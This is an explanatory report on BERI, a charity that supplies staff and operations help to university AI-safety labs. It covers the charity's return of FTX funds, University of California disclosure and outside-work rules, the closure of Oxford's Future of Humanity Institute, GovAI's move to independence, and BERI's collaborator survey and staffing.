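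BERI went through settlement proceedings to return its FTX money. It shared the outcome on the EA Forum because many readers there had also received FTX money and might face similar demands. One commenter called it a good decision both ethically and strategically.

BERI probably returned $389,745 of FTX money. Its 2023 tax return lists that amount as "return of grant funds" without naming FTX, but 2023 was the year after FTX collapsed, and BERI returned only $16,509 in 2024. However, $389,745 is almost four times the $100,000 that BERI had received from the Future Fund by July 2022. If it was all FTX money, BERI must have received more after that date or from another part of FTX. The amount could also include money returned to other donors.

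Habryka reported in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects, had asked a court to approve a much larger settlement, for all of the $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. A reply to the post said that the charity had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute.

BERI's accounts show $724,671 in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2022. Returning $389,745 would have used more than half of that, but BERI still had $697,155 a year later. It must therefore have had enough unspent FTX money or new income to cover nearly all of the cost, and there is no sign that it took money earmarked for other groups. A project that FTX had funded could still have ended early or needed a new donor.

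A laboratory can be in a worse position if it has already spent the money. Suppose a failed donor gave $100,000 for its work and the laboratory has spent $60,000 on wages. If the charity has to return the full amount, it must find $60,000 elsewhere, and it can't take this from another laboratory's restricted grant. The laboratory's agreement with the charity should therefore specify who would cover such a shortfall and how much notice the assistant would get.

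## Getting and keeping the university's agreement

Even if a laboratory and a charity agree on wages, equipment and notice, the university can refuse the assistant an account or tell the professor to stop. It is more likely to do so if it first hears of the arrangement from an auditor. The University of California (UC) disclosure rules for professors are a useful example because they are public and apply to BERI's first partner, CHAI.

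### Outside positions and time

University of California professors report outside work under rules that took effect in July 2024. *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2022) is a draft of those rules, which cover both paid and unpaid work. A professor with at least a half-time post needs approval before taking a job with a nonprofit, running it or administering a research grant through it. Approval usually lasts a year. Consulting for a nonprofit or sitting on its board only has to go in the professor's annual report.

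UCLA has given its professors conflicting advice about reporting board service. *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* exempts unpaid service on a nonprofit's board from reporting, but the *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo* lists board service without that exemption. A professor on BERI's board should report it, since this takes a few minutes and avoids an argument later. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that UC manages, has a stricter rule. Its *Requirements and Policies Manual* requires employees to get approval even for unpaid board service.

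UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* requires professors to apply for approval at least 45 days before the activity starts. They also have to file the annual report by September 30, even if they have nothing to put in it, and the public can inspect it.

UC limits outside work to 39 days a year for professors on academic-year contracts and 48 days for those on full-year contracts. In 2017 BERI expected Andrew Critch, its founder, to spend at most one day a week managing it. A UC professor on an academic-year contract who spent one day a week on outside work would use all 39 days, because the academic year lasts about 39 weeks. Summer work has no limit unless UC is also paying the professor then, in which case the limit is one day a week.

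A professor who teaches, grades or supervises a student needs written approval, usually from the department chair, before involving the student in the professor's outside work. A professor on BERI's board would therefore need approval before asking their own doctoral student to help screen BERI's applicants. If BERI pays the student to work on the laboratory's own research, that is arguably not outside work, but the professor should still ask the chair because a student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor.

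### Form 700-U

Form 700-U is a California form on which a project's lead researcher reports financial ties to a private funder. The University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* (2018) requires the lead researcher to file it before the university gives final acceptance to a private grant, a contract or a gift meant for a particular project, researcher or laboratory, and again within 30 days of a renewal. The form covers positions with the funder, investments of $2,000 or more, income or loans of $500 or more, gifts of $50 or more and travel payments.

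If there is nothing to report, the review ends. An independent committee has to examine the tie if the professor is a director, officer or employee of the funder, or has received $10,000 or more from it in the past year. The university can't spend the money until the review is finished, and the San Francisco campus won't accept it before then, according to UCSF's *Statement of Economic Interest Form (700-U)*. The committee can recommend taking the money, refusing it or attaching conditions. *Disclosure Requirements in Research* (Auriti and Morgan, 2019) gives examples of conditions, such as telling laboratory members about the tie or appointing an independent monitor.

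The University of California's *List of "Exempt Organizations"* names more than 100 funders whose support doesn't require the form, including the Ford and Sloan foundations. Nonprofit educational institutions are also exempt. BERI is not on the list, and neither is Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name.

The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that issues the form, treats meals as gifts and adds up all gifts from the same source. If BERI funds a professor's research through UC and also buys the professor several lunches, the professor may have to report the lunches. A board member doesn't have to report BERI's reimbursement for a trip on board business.

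A professor who only receives BERI's services will often not need the form. UC's policy covers in-kind help only when it comes under a material transfer agreement, which is a contract for handing over research materials. An assistant on BERI's payroll does not come under one. But the FPPC's instructions also mention funds a donor earmarks for a specific researcher. A cautious campus might apply this to a grant BERI holds for a named laboratory, so the professor should ask.

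| Professor's tie to the nonprofit | Report of outside work | Form 700-U, if the nonprofit also funds the research through UC |
|---|---|---|
| Only receives its services | Usually none | Required, but often with nothing to report |
| Unpaid board member | Annual report | Committee review |
| Paid consultant | Annual report | Review, by a committee if payments reach $10,000 in a year |
| Employee or executive | Approval beforehand and annual report | Committee review |

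The first row has become less certain. According to the University of California's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions*, UC now counts employees supported by an outside source as compensation for outside work. UCSF's *Issuance of Revised APM 025 effective 7-1-24* (2023), written for researchers who are not faculty, excludes gifts if the giver doesn't expect anything in return, such as "specific research activities." A professor who does no work for BERI has no outside work for the assistant to compensate. But if the professor advises BERI for free, a campus could decide that the assistant is payment for the advice.

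### What federal funders need to know

Federal agencies ask applicants to list their other research support, partly to avoid paying twice for the same work. Staff from an outside nonprofit generally count as support. Auriti and Morgan's slides on the 2019 rules explain that the National Institutes of Health asks about laboratory personnel and employees supplied in kind, even by another organization. They also explain that the National Science Foundation, a more likely funder of AI research, asks about any project that takes the professor's time, even if the support is only in kind. Congress has since adopted a definition of support that also includes employees.

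A research assistant or engineer therefore belongs on the list. It is less clear whether a small service does, such as three hours of copy editing on a paper, because it takes almost none of the professor's time. The university's grants office can say whether the agency expects it to be reported.

If BERI pays an assistant $26,000 a year and the professor supervises them for two hours of a 40-hour week, the professor would list BERI as the source, $26,000 as the value and 0.6 person-months a year as the time. That time counts toward the professor's total, and UCLA reminds its faculty that the total can't exceed 100 percent. If an applicant leaves out support, the agency can disallow costs, suspend the award or, in serious cases, bar the applicant from future funding.

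### The rule that grants go through the university

An older University of California (UC) policy could cause a support organization more trouble than any of these forms. Under the *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994), anyone who is on UC's payroll or uses its facilities must apply for outside funding through the university. When UC works with another organization, the award to UC must include all the resources for the part of the work that UC employees direct.

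If CHAI's professors directed the engineers whom Open Philanthropy paid for through BERI, then under a strict reading of the policy, the money should have gone to UC. BERI could answer that it is not a UC employee and applied for its own grant. It has worked openly with CHAI since 2017, and a Berkeley administrator endorsed its help in writing, so the campus has presumably accepted some version of the arrangement. Other campuses may read the policy differently.

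Chancellors can grant exceptions in unusual circumstances. The professor has to keep university work clearly separate from work for the outside body, which may not use the university's name. UC San Diego (2026) looks for a "compelling reason." UCLA's *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (2022) requires support from the department chair and dean before a vice chancellor decides. UCLA makes no exceptions for people on H-1B visas or for projects that overlap with their research at UCLA.

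The ban on overlap makes this process a poor fit for BERI, whose assistants help with the professor's existing research. A professor would do better to describe the arrangement to the contracts and grants office, ask whether it counts as an award, and get the answer in writing before a donor pays.

UCLA has simpler procedures for some organizations it knows well. Professors affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a nonprofit network of economists, can use a shorter request form. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, can submit proposals under standing agreements with UCLA without needing an exception each time. A support organization with several groups on one campus could ask for a similar arrangement.

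### The administrators' case

UC's 1994 policy exists to protect research ethics, personnel rules, intellectual property, insurance and the recovery of overhead. An administrator may therefore have good reasons to distrust an outside charity, even if the charity is honest and the professor is happy with it.

If BERI pays an assistant $13,000, a UC campus loses about $7,700 in overhead that it would have added to the same wages at its average full rate. Researchers reply that the assistant is helping the university's own laboratory and that the donor might never have given the money to the university. This is a good answer for a remote assistant working 10 hours a week, but a weaker one for an engineer who occupies a desk for two years. In that case, the charity should offer to pay for the space.

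Liability is harder to settle. An engineer on BERI's payroll might delete another group's data or injure a student while moving a server. UC's liability coverage doesn't extend to work outside university employment, but the injured student could still sue UC because a UC professor was giving the instructions. BERI can point out that it is the employer and insures its own workers. The university should ask for proof of that insurance, have the policy cover claims against the university too, and get BERI to agree to pay for harm its staff cause. Even if the contract settles who pays, a court could still hold the university partly responsible.

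BERI shouldn't expect UC to make the same promise in return. UC can't accept liability for an outside organization's actions without approval from the Regents, its governing board, and few administrators would ask the Regents to approve a contract for a part-time assistant.

Auditors and ethics committees may also lose track of the work. UC's auditors can examine a university purchase, but they have no automatic right to see BERI's books. An assistant could pay people online to rate a chatbot's answers before anyone realizes that the study needs ethics approval. BERI has its own auditor, and the ethics rules apply whoever pays, but an ethics committee can't review a study it doesn't know about. The charity should confirm that a study has approval before paying any participants, and send the university a yearly list of its staff, projects and spending in each laboratory.

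Such a record can be short. Teesside University, in Britain, has an entry in its public list of research projects titled *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*, which gives a one-line description and the dates, January to December 2021.

Administrators also have to consider how the arrangement affects other staff and laboratories. A university assistant may earn less than BERI's assistant for similar work, and a laboratory outside BERI's mission may wait months for help that its neighbor gets in days. Professors would say that research funding has always been unequal, since a laboratory with a large federal grant can also hire more people. That answers the complaint about laboratories better than the one about pay. The charity can set wages close to the university's for similar jobs, advertise openly and refuse to replace university staff, but it can't do much for the laboratories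 it doesn't support.

The last objection is that outside help may make the university less likely to improve its own services. Professors who can go to BERI have less reason to complain about purchasing, and they are often the ones with enough influence to change it. Researchers reply that they can't leave a project idle for two years while a committee reforms the purchasing office. I know of no study that tests whether support organizations delay reform, and a few small collaborations probably have little effect on a campus the size of Berkeley.

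The university could still learn from these requests. In 2017 BERI planned to keep a log for its funders of each request and its reasons for helping or refusing. It also planned to check whether someone else could do the task. If BERI also gave the department a version of the log without personal details, an administrator could see that, for example, 12 of 30 requests were for the same kind of software subscription, and fix the problem.

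### What to put in writing

The professor usually has no authority to sign for the university, so the contracts office or another authorized official has to sign. For a remote assistant on a short contract, an exchange of letters may be enough. Staff who work on campus or use confidential data need a fuller agreement.

| Subject | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which laboratory, people and services it covers, and which work needs separate approval |
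| Contacts | A named person and a deputy at both the charity and the university |
| Employment | Who hires, pays, insures, supervises and dismisses the staff |
| Costs | Any charge for space, computing or administration |
| Property | Who owns code, inventions and equipment |
| Data | What the staff can access, and who closes their accounts |
| Publication | The researchers' freedom to publish, and how papers acknowledge the charity |
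| Publicity | When the charity can use the university's name or logo |
| Complaints | Who investigates, and what the two organizations can tell each other |
| Termination | Notice, unpaid wages, unfinished work and the return of property |

The University of California already has a standard for the publication clause. Its *Guidelines for Disclosure and Review of Financial Interest in Private Sponsors* (2019) allow a sponsor a short delay to comment or file a patent application, but don't let the sponsor require a review before publication. Researchers should also name their sponsors in their papers. A charity that only wants to help should have no difficulty accepting these terms.

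The publicity clause matters more for BERI than for most charities because "Berkeley" is in its name. BERI should be able to list CHAI as a partner, with permission, but its job advertisements should make clear that BERI is the employer and is independent of the university. Otherwise, applicants could reasonably think they were applying for a university job.

### How the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does it

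Universities have long worked alongside people employed by other nonprofits. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy US charity that supports biomedical research, employs selected professors for renewable terms of several years while they keep their university titles and laboratories. It pays their salaries, benefits and research budgets, and it also employs many of the people in their laboratories. UC is already familiar with the idea, since Jennifer Doudna was an HHMI investigator at UC Berkeley when she shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

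HHMI signs a formal agreement with each host university. It pays for the laboratory space its scientists use, which addresses much of the complaint about overhead. It generally assigns inventions to the host, which handles the patents, but HHMI keeps the right to use the inventions in research. HHMI's investigators must spend at least three-quarters of their time on research, so the host knows how much teaching and committee work to expect.

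BERI couldn't easily copy all of this. HHMI has an endowment of more than $20 billion and spends millions of dollars on each investigator, which makes months of negotiation worthwhile. If an agreement for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT took $10,000 of lawyers' time, the legal work would cost a third as much as the group's $30,000 grant.

But BERI could write one standard agreement for every group at a university and add a page for each new job. The terms on space and inventions would be the most useful to borrow. HHMI's example also shows that a university can accept divided employment when it knows who is responsible for what, but it is weaker evidence that a university would go to the same trouble for a small charity that brings it much less money and prestige.

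### Signs of trouble

Relations can go wrong even when everyone has signed an agreement. At worst the group may not survive, as with the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 after a long conflict with its faculty at Oxford. A lab manager can often notice smaller problems early:

- New assistants wait weeks for accounts that earlier ones got in days. The lab manager should ask the IT office what changed, because someone there may have an unanswered question about security or insurance.
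- The department keeps discovering people it didn't know were there. The charity should send it a current list of names, supervisors and end dates, and update the list whenever someone starts or leaves.
- The professor turns to the charity after the university has refused a request. The charity should ask why the university refused, and decline if the reason was a rule that still applies.
- Assistants get different instructions from the professor and the charity about hours or leave. All three should meet and put the answer in writing that week.
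- University staff complain that outsiders are doing their jobs. The department should compare the duties, and the charity should stop hiring for any that overlap until the university has resolved the complaint.
- The charity or a donor starts asking to approve papers or choose research topics. The professor should refuse and tell the department chair.
- Routine requests start going to the dean or the university's lawyers. The professor should ask for a meeting, find out which objection is behind the change and offer to pause new hiring while they settle it.

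If the university still objects after that meeting, the professor should ask for an end date that gives the charity time to pay its staff through their notice periods and the university time to decide which of them it wants to hire.

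## The Future of Humanity Institute and its faculty at Oxford

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) even though it had more money than it managed to spend and several outside bodies were willing to help it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project to study the biggest risks and opportunities facing humanity, including advanced AI. It lasted 19 years and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Much of what outsiders know about its administration comes from its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the start and warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete.

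### What the faculty controlled

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its staff were university employees on university pay scales. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so in the early years FHI had to choose some researchers partly for work that those members would understand. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career. He thinks this also kept out people from underrepresented groups.

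The faculty controlled FHI's money as well as its posts. Grants went into a faculty account, and the faculty could stop FHI from raising more.

FHI's own hiring policy made it more vulnerable. Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI gave people two- or three-year contracts and extended perhaps 30 percent of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that FHI always had to be hiring. Suppose an institute has 30 people on three-year contracts, with 10 contracts ending each year and three of those extended. A faculty that blocked new hiring could shrink the institute to nine people in three years without dismissing anyone.

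### Slow grants and slow hiring

An FHI administrator needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes per email, that is about 15 hours of work. FHI staff began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit for this amount of effort.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a donor offered to pay for this. But the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Ough adds in a later book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), that FHI once lost a new hire because the faculty was slow.

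The largest sum at stake was the £13.3 million Open Philanthropy granted FHI in 2018. The donation behind it was then the largest in the faculty's history. Sandberg writes that "a large part" of it went unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to process hiring and later because it froze hiring. Sandberg gives no figure, but even a quarter of the grant would be about £3.3 million, twice what Open Philanthropy had given FHI the year before. A donor planning a grant of that size should ask the department how many appointments it can handle in a year.

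### The freeze and the closure

Some people at FHI foresaw the trouble. In 2019 they listed things that could destroy the institute, and many suggested administrative problems, including a hiring freeze. Ough implies that nobody did much with the list.

A freeze on hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2020. Sandberg and the institute's closing statement attribute it to the faculty, while Ough writes that the university froze hiring. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, but over the next few years it lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. At that point, FHI had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

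In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologized for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. During the suspension he couldn't contact his colleagues, who told Ough that the university wouldn't discuss FHI's future with them because it was a matter for the director. Any group that depends on one professor could have the same problem, so it should have a deputy whom the university accepts as its representative.

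To solve the problem, FHI's senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to have Bostrom lead only research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. Many were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued their connection to the university.

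In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 an IT worker told one researcher, Lewis Hammond, that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Oxford closed the institute on April 16, 2024.

### What outside help could do

BERI had planned from the start to support FHI, but there is little public evidence of what it did. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists one small grant of about $17,000, which the donor Jed McCaleb gave BERI in 2021 for the center, then part of FHI.

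Other organizations provided much more. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, through a UK charity called Effective Ventures Foundation. In December 2022 the same charity received £1.5 million for the Oxford offices that FHI shared with several other organizations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. FHI had been under the freeze for about two years by then, so it couldn't freely hire people to work in the offices that donors were willing to pay for. University rules also applied to FHI's staff, as Oxford employees, even in a building that others helped to pay for. For example, they couldn't use the building's nap room.

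Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* describes a charity that existed partly to support FHI and registered in November 2020, around the time the freeze began. Bostrom chaired it, and its trustees included Singh and Jaan Tallinn. In the year to March 2022, the foundation took in about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, very little compared with FHI's grants. Its accounts for the next two years were long overdue by August 2025, so it is hard to tell whether it did anything more for FHI.

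Money that went through the university was subject to the freeze. After a grant in May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.12 million over two years for FHI's programs for early-career researchers, to be paid through Oxford. The freeze also covered new research scholars, so FHI couldn't use the money to take any on unless the faculty made an exception.

FHI once asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this "did not go down well." A donor can reasonably ask a university how it will spend a grant, but a faculty may see it as a threat when its largest donor bypasses it to ask for changes in how it is run.

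The table compares what an outside charity could have done about FHI's main problems with what it would have had to leave to Oxford.

| FHI's problem | What a charity could do | What it had to leave to Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers for the COVID-19 project | Hire them itself | Letting Kulveit lead the project |
| Small grants stuck in the system | Hold the money and pay the bills | Moving money already at the university |
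| Too few administrators | Pay for more | Letting them act for the faculty |
| The freeze on hiring | Employ people on its own payroll | Creating university posts |
| Contracts about to end | Offer researchers another job | Renewing the contracts |
| The director's suspension | Very little | Deciding who could speak for FHI |

The COVID-19 project is the clearest case where BERI's usual service could have helped. If BERI had hired the engineers, the university wouldn't have needed to accept the grant. During the freeze, a charity could have employed new researchers and seated them next to FHI's staff, but the faculty had decided that FHI shouldn't grow and would probably have seen this as a way around its decision.

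### Whose fault it was

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." FHI wanted to move fast and change direction often, while the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze and other new restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018.

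Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI in the early 2010s, objected that this account is incomplete. Ough quotes him as writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." In his view, FHI was right to fight for its intellectual independence but also fought over many rules that had nothing to do with it.

When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. He got to know the man and began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. FHI's earlier habits had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. Later the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a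 visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

This is good evidence that the relationship could be repaired in 2011, but Ó hÉigeartaigh left years before the freeze. He suspects that by then both sides were too frustrated for monthly meetings to work.

The other complaints about FHI that Ough reports are minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and traveled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Each of these would take an administrator perhaps an hour to deal with, but administrators who face one every week will start to expect trouble from the same people.

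Criticism also came from inside FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back administratively by about a year. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

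Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. He writes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics or in getting along with its faculty, and that it several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He recommends finding friendly people in the university who can translate between the two sides. He also thinks FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Its administrators made up for some of this by working extreme hours, and at least one former colleague thought FHI should have fixed the cause instead of praising them for the long hours.

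Oxford's statement on the closure says only that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and recognizes FHI's important contribution to its field. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement, and Timpson declined to comment. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision.

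The email can't have helped, but the timing supports him, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom the university had consulted in an earlier review of FHI's position, also recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article about the closure, noted that the faculty's reasons for the freeze were not public, and they still aren't. Outsiders also don't know how many hours the faculty's administrators spent on FHI, whether the faculty set conditions for lifting the freeze, or whether FHI's grants paid for any extra staff in the faculty office. If the faculty offered to lift the freeze in return for better procedures and FHI refused, Sandberg's account is much less convincing.

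The Global Priorities Institute was in the same faculty, also studied big questions about the future, and outlasted FHI, though it too has since closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. An institute of this general kind could therefore operate under the faculty's rules. But FHI had many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the same rules probably caused it more trouble.

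I think both sides were probably partly right. The faculty had too few administrators for an institute of FHI's size, and FHI used up much of their time and goodwill on things that didn't matter. More donor money would have made the shortage worse if it had paid for more researchers but no more administrators.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, was part of FHI. It left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, before FHI closed.

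Sandberg writes that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford wouldn't let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his status there. GovAI added that it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because the administrative burden would be much lower. The DeepMind job thus seems to have determined when GovAI left, while the bureaucracy made leaving more attractive.

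GovAI gained more freedom to hire, raise funds and plan new programs, according to its acting director, Ben Garfinkel. It raised $3.8 million in 2021, while FHI was still under the freeze. It also planned an annual conference, research prizes for students and more advice to policymakers.

In return, it lost its official place at Oxford and had to build its own administration. Several of its senior people spent months arranging fiscal sponsorship with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, and setting up a new management structure, an advisory board and a website.

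GovAI also had to make its own rules on conflicts of interest. A reader of its announcement asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies if an employee of one helped lead it. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions, and it later published a policy. Dafoe became its president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel ran the organization. If GovAI had stayed at Oxford, the university's refusal to allow the dual appointment would have settled most of the conflict-of-interest question.

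When GovAI relaunched after the break, it was still in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI. GovAI then had a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe. Its *Team* page has since listed at least 20 people, though some are visitors or scholars. Independence doesn't explain all of this growth, since interest in AI policy grew enormously over the same years, but GovAI could hardly have doubled in size under FHI's freeze.

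GovAI was also unusually easy to move out of the university, because most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, and its research needed little equipment. A robotics laboratory that depends on doctoral students and a university workshop would lose much more by leaving.

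## Judging whether the arrangement is worth having

Most groups can't leave their university as easily as GovAI did, so they and their donors need to know how much outside help benefits them if they stay. The main published figures come from BERI's January 2022 survey of people it had helped.

### BERI's survey of its collaborators

BERI sent the survey to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. It had helped 47 of them in 2021, and it added some others who had worked with it especially closely before then. The survey was anonymous, and 28 people replied. On average, they reported that:

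- 35 percent of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise.
- 54 percent would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researchers' time or effort.
- 1 percent became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

The last figure depends on one person's answer. Only 23 people answered that question, and 22 of them said zero. The other said 20 percent, which makes the average about 0.9 percent, and BERI rounded it up.

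BERI weighted every answer equally, as if everyone had the same number of projects, though it acknowledged that they didn't. Suppose the person who said 20 percent had 50 projects with BERI and the other 22 people had two each. BERI would then have made 10 of 94 projects harder, or about 11 percent. If that person had five projects and the others had ten each, BERI would have made one project in 225 harder. The 35 and 54 percent figures have the same weakness.

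Those two figures add up to 89 percent. The other 11 percent are presumably projects that would have gone just as well without BERI, such as a purchase the university could have made equally fast, though BERI did not ask about them directly. The 1 percent can't be subtracted from this remainder because it comes from a separate question that fewer people answered.

### How far to trust the answers

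BERI had an interest in good survey results, and so did the respondents, who were getting a free service and probably wanted it to continue. Anonymity made it easier to complain. But BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, who would remember the details better but were also more likely to be satisfied. Someone who tried BERI once in 2019 and gave up was unlikely to receive the survey, and academics BERI had turned down were not sent it.

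Thirty people, more than half of those who got the survey, did not answer it. If none of them had a project that depended on BERI, the 35 percent would fall to about 17 percent. That assumption is harsh, because busy researchers ignore surveys for many reasons, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied.

The questions also required people to imagine what would have happened without BERI. A professor who remembers the university refusing a request may forget that a colleague's grant could have paid for it. And a project that would not have happened without BERI isn't necessarily valuable. When help is free, a professor has reason to ask for anything worth slightly more than the trouble of asking, including a redesigned website that few people will visit. Getting an important experiment done two months earlier could be worth far more, but BERI's survey would count it only among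 the projects that would have happened anyway.

In the written comments, respondents praised BERI's speed and how little administrative work it required of them. One person wasn't sure they could have set up an organization without BERI. Five of the ten favorable comments that BERI published praise the respondent's contact there. BERI had only one full-time core employee until 2023, so that contact was probably Sawyer Bernath in most cases. The survey is therefore partly evidence of how well Bernath did the job, and Bernath no longer runs BERI.

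Only two people made real complaints. One found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not" and thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. Another left their organization, no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move their operations to a different provider, but would have liked BERI's help to continue for longer. Two others answered the question about dislikes, one saying that there wasn't more of BERI and the other that nothing came to mind. BERI left out one comment because it couldn't make it anonymous.

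I think the survey is good evidence that BERI helped many of these people do things faster, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. BERI was also much smaller at the time of the survey than in 2026, when it reported more than 115 collaborations.

### Later surveys and outside evaluations

BERI seems to have no collaborator survey later than the one from January 2022. In July 2023, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* referred applicants to "recent collaborator survey results," probably the January 2022 results. BERI's transparency page lists no later survey or outside evaluation.

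BERI used to end its annual reports with predictions about its own activities, and in January 2024 it added a list of goals so that readers could hold it to account. Readers can use the predictions and goals to check whether BERI did what it planned, but BERI could meet every goal for new collaborators without saving anyone much time.

Its funders have not published an evaluation either. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund planned to look back at BERI, but no result appears to be public. Open Philanthropy based its first grant on an impression and its grant for engineers at CHAI on conversations, and BERI's staff reviewed both grant descriptions before publication. Open Philanthropy's description of its grant for the 2024 cohort covers BERI's services but doesn't assess the earlier ones. The funders kept giving BERI money and may well have assessed it privately, but an outsider can't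 tell whether they measured anything.

Charity Navigator's full marks for BERI do not cover results, and no independent study seems to have measured what BERI's help achieved.

BERI could run such a study if it has more good applicants than places. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery and, a year later, compare the selected and unselected groups from the lottery. With a few dozen groups the comparison would be rough, but it would avoid asking people to guess what would have happened without the support.

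### Depending on a few people

BERI's core staff have little time for each group. In *BERI is Hiring*, Elizabeth Cooper, then the deputy, recorded spending 35 percent of her week on direct support. If the director in 2024 spent the same share, the two of them had about 28 hours a week for this work. BERI worked with 37 university groups at the start of that year, so each could expect about 45 minutes a week on average.

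With 115 collaborations, the same two people would have less than 15 minutes a week for each. To keep each at 45 minutes, BERI would need about six people who divided their time as Cooper did. It may need fewer, since a collaboration that only involves paying one assistant each month takes little attention once it is running. A group should still ask how many other collaborations its contact looks after.

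BERI seldom hires core staff, but in 2026 it offered $110,000 to $150,000 a year for a deputy who would be the director's "long-term successor." This is sensible planning, and BERI has promoted a deputy before, when Cooper succeeded Bernath. But until a new deputy has learned the job, BERI would have trouble replacing its director quickly.

When a staff member leaves, the groups lose time while nobody does that person's work, and again while the replacement is trained. BERI expects a new deputy to spend more time on management and daily meetings during the first months, and those meetings also take up the director's time. The board could not easily fill the gap. Siviq's copy of the 2024 tax return lists the board's two unpaid members, Andrew Critch and Jess Riedel, at one hour a week each.

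Before putting someone on a charity's payroll, a lab manager should ask who would run the payroll if the director were ill for a month, whether that person already has access to the bank account, and where the charity keeps the group's contracts. The group can also occasionally send a routine request to a second person at the charity to see whether anyone else can handle it.

### Planning an exit

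A group may have to leave because the charity closes, changes its priorities or loses a donor. The group may also close, as FHI did, or outgrow the charity, as MATS did.

The plan can be one page listing everything that is in the charity's name. The times below are rough.

| What the charity provides | Where it could go | Time to allow |
|---|---|---|
| A full-time engineer | A university post | Three to four months if the university has to advertise |
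| A part-time assistant | Another sponsor's payroll | A few weeks, if the sponsor has room |
| Software and cloud accounts | The university or another sponsor | A month, with both accounts running |
| Equipment | The university, as a gift | Until both sides agree who will insure and maintain it |
| Unspent money for the group | Another charity that the donor accepts | As long as the donor and both charities take to agree |

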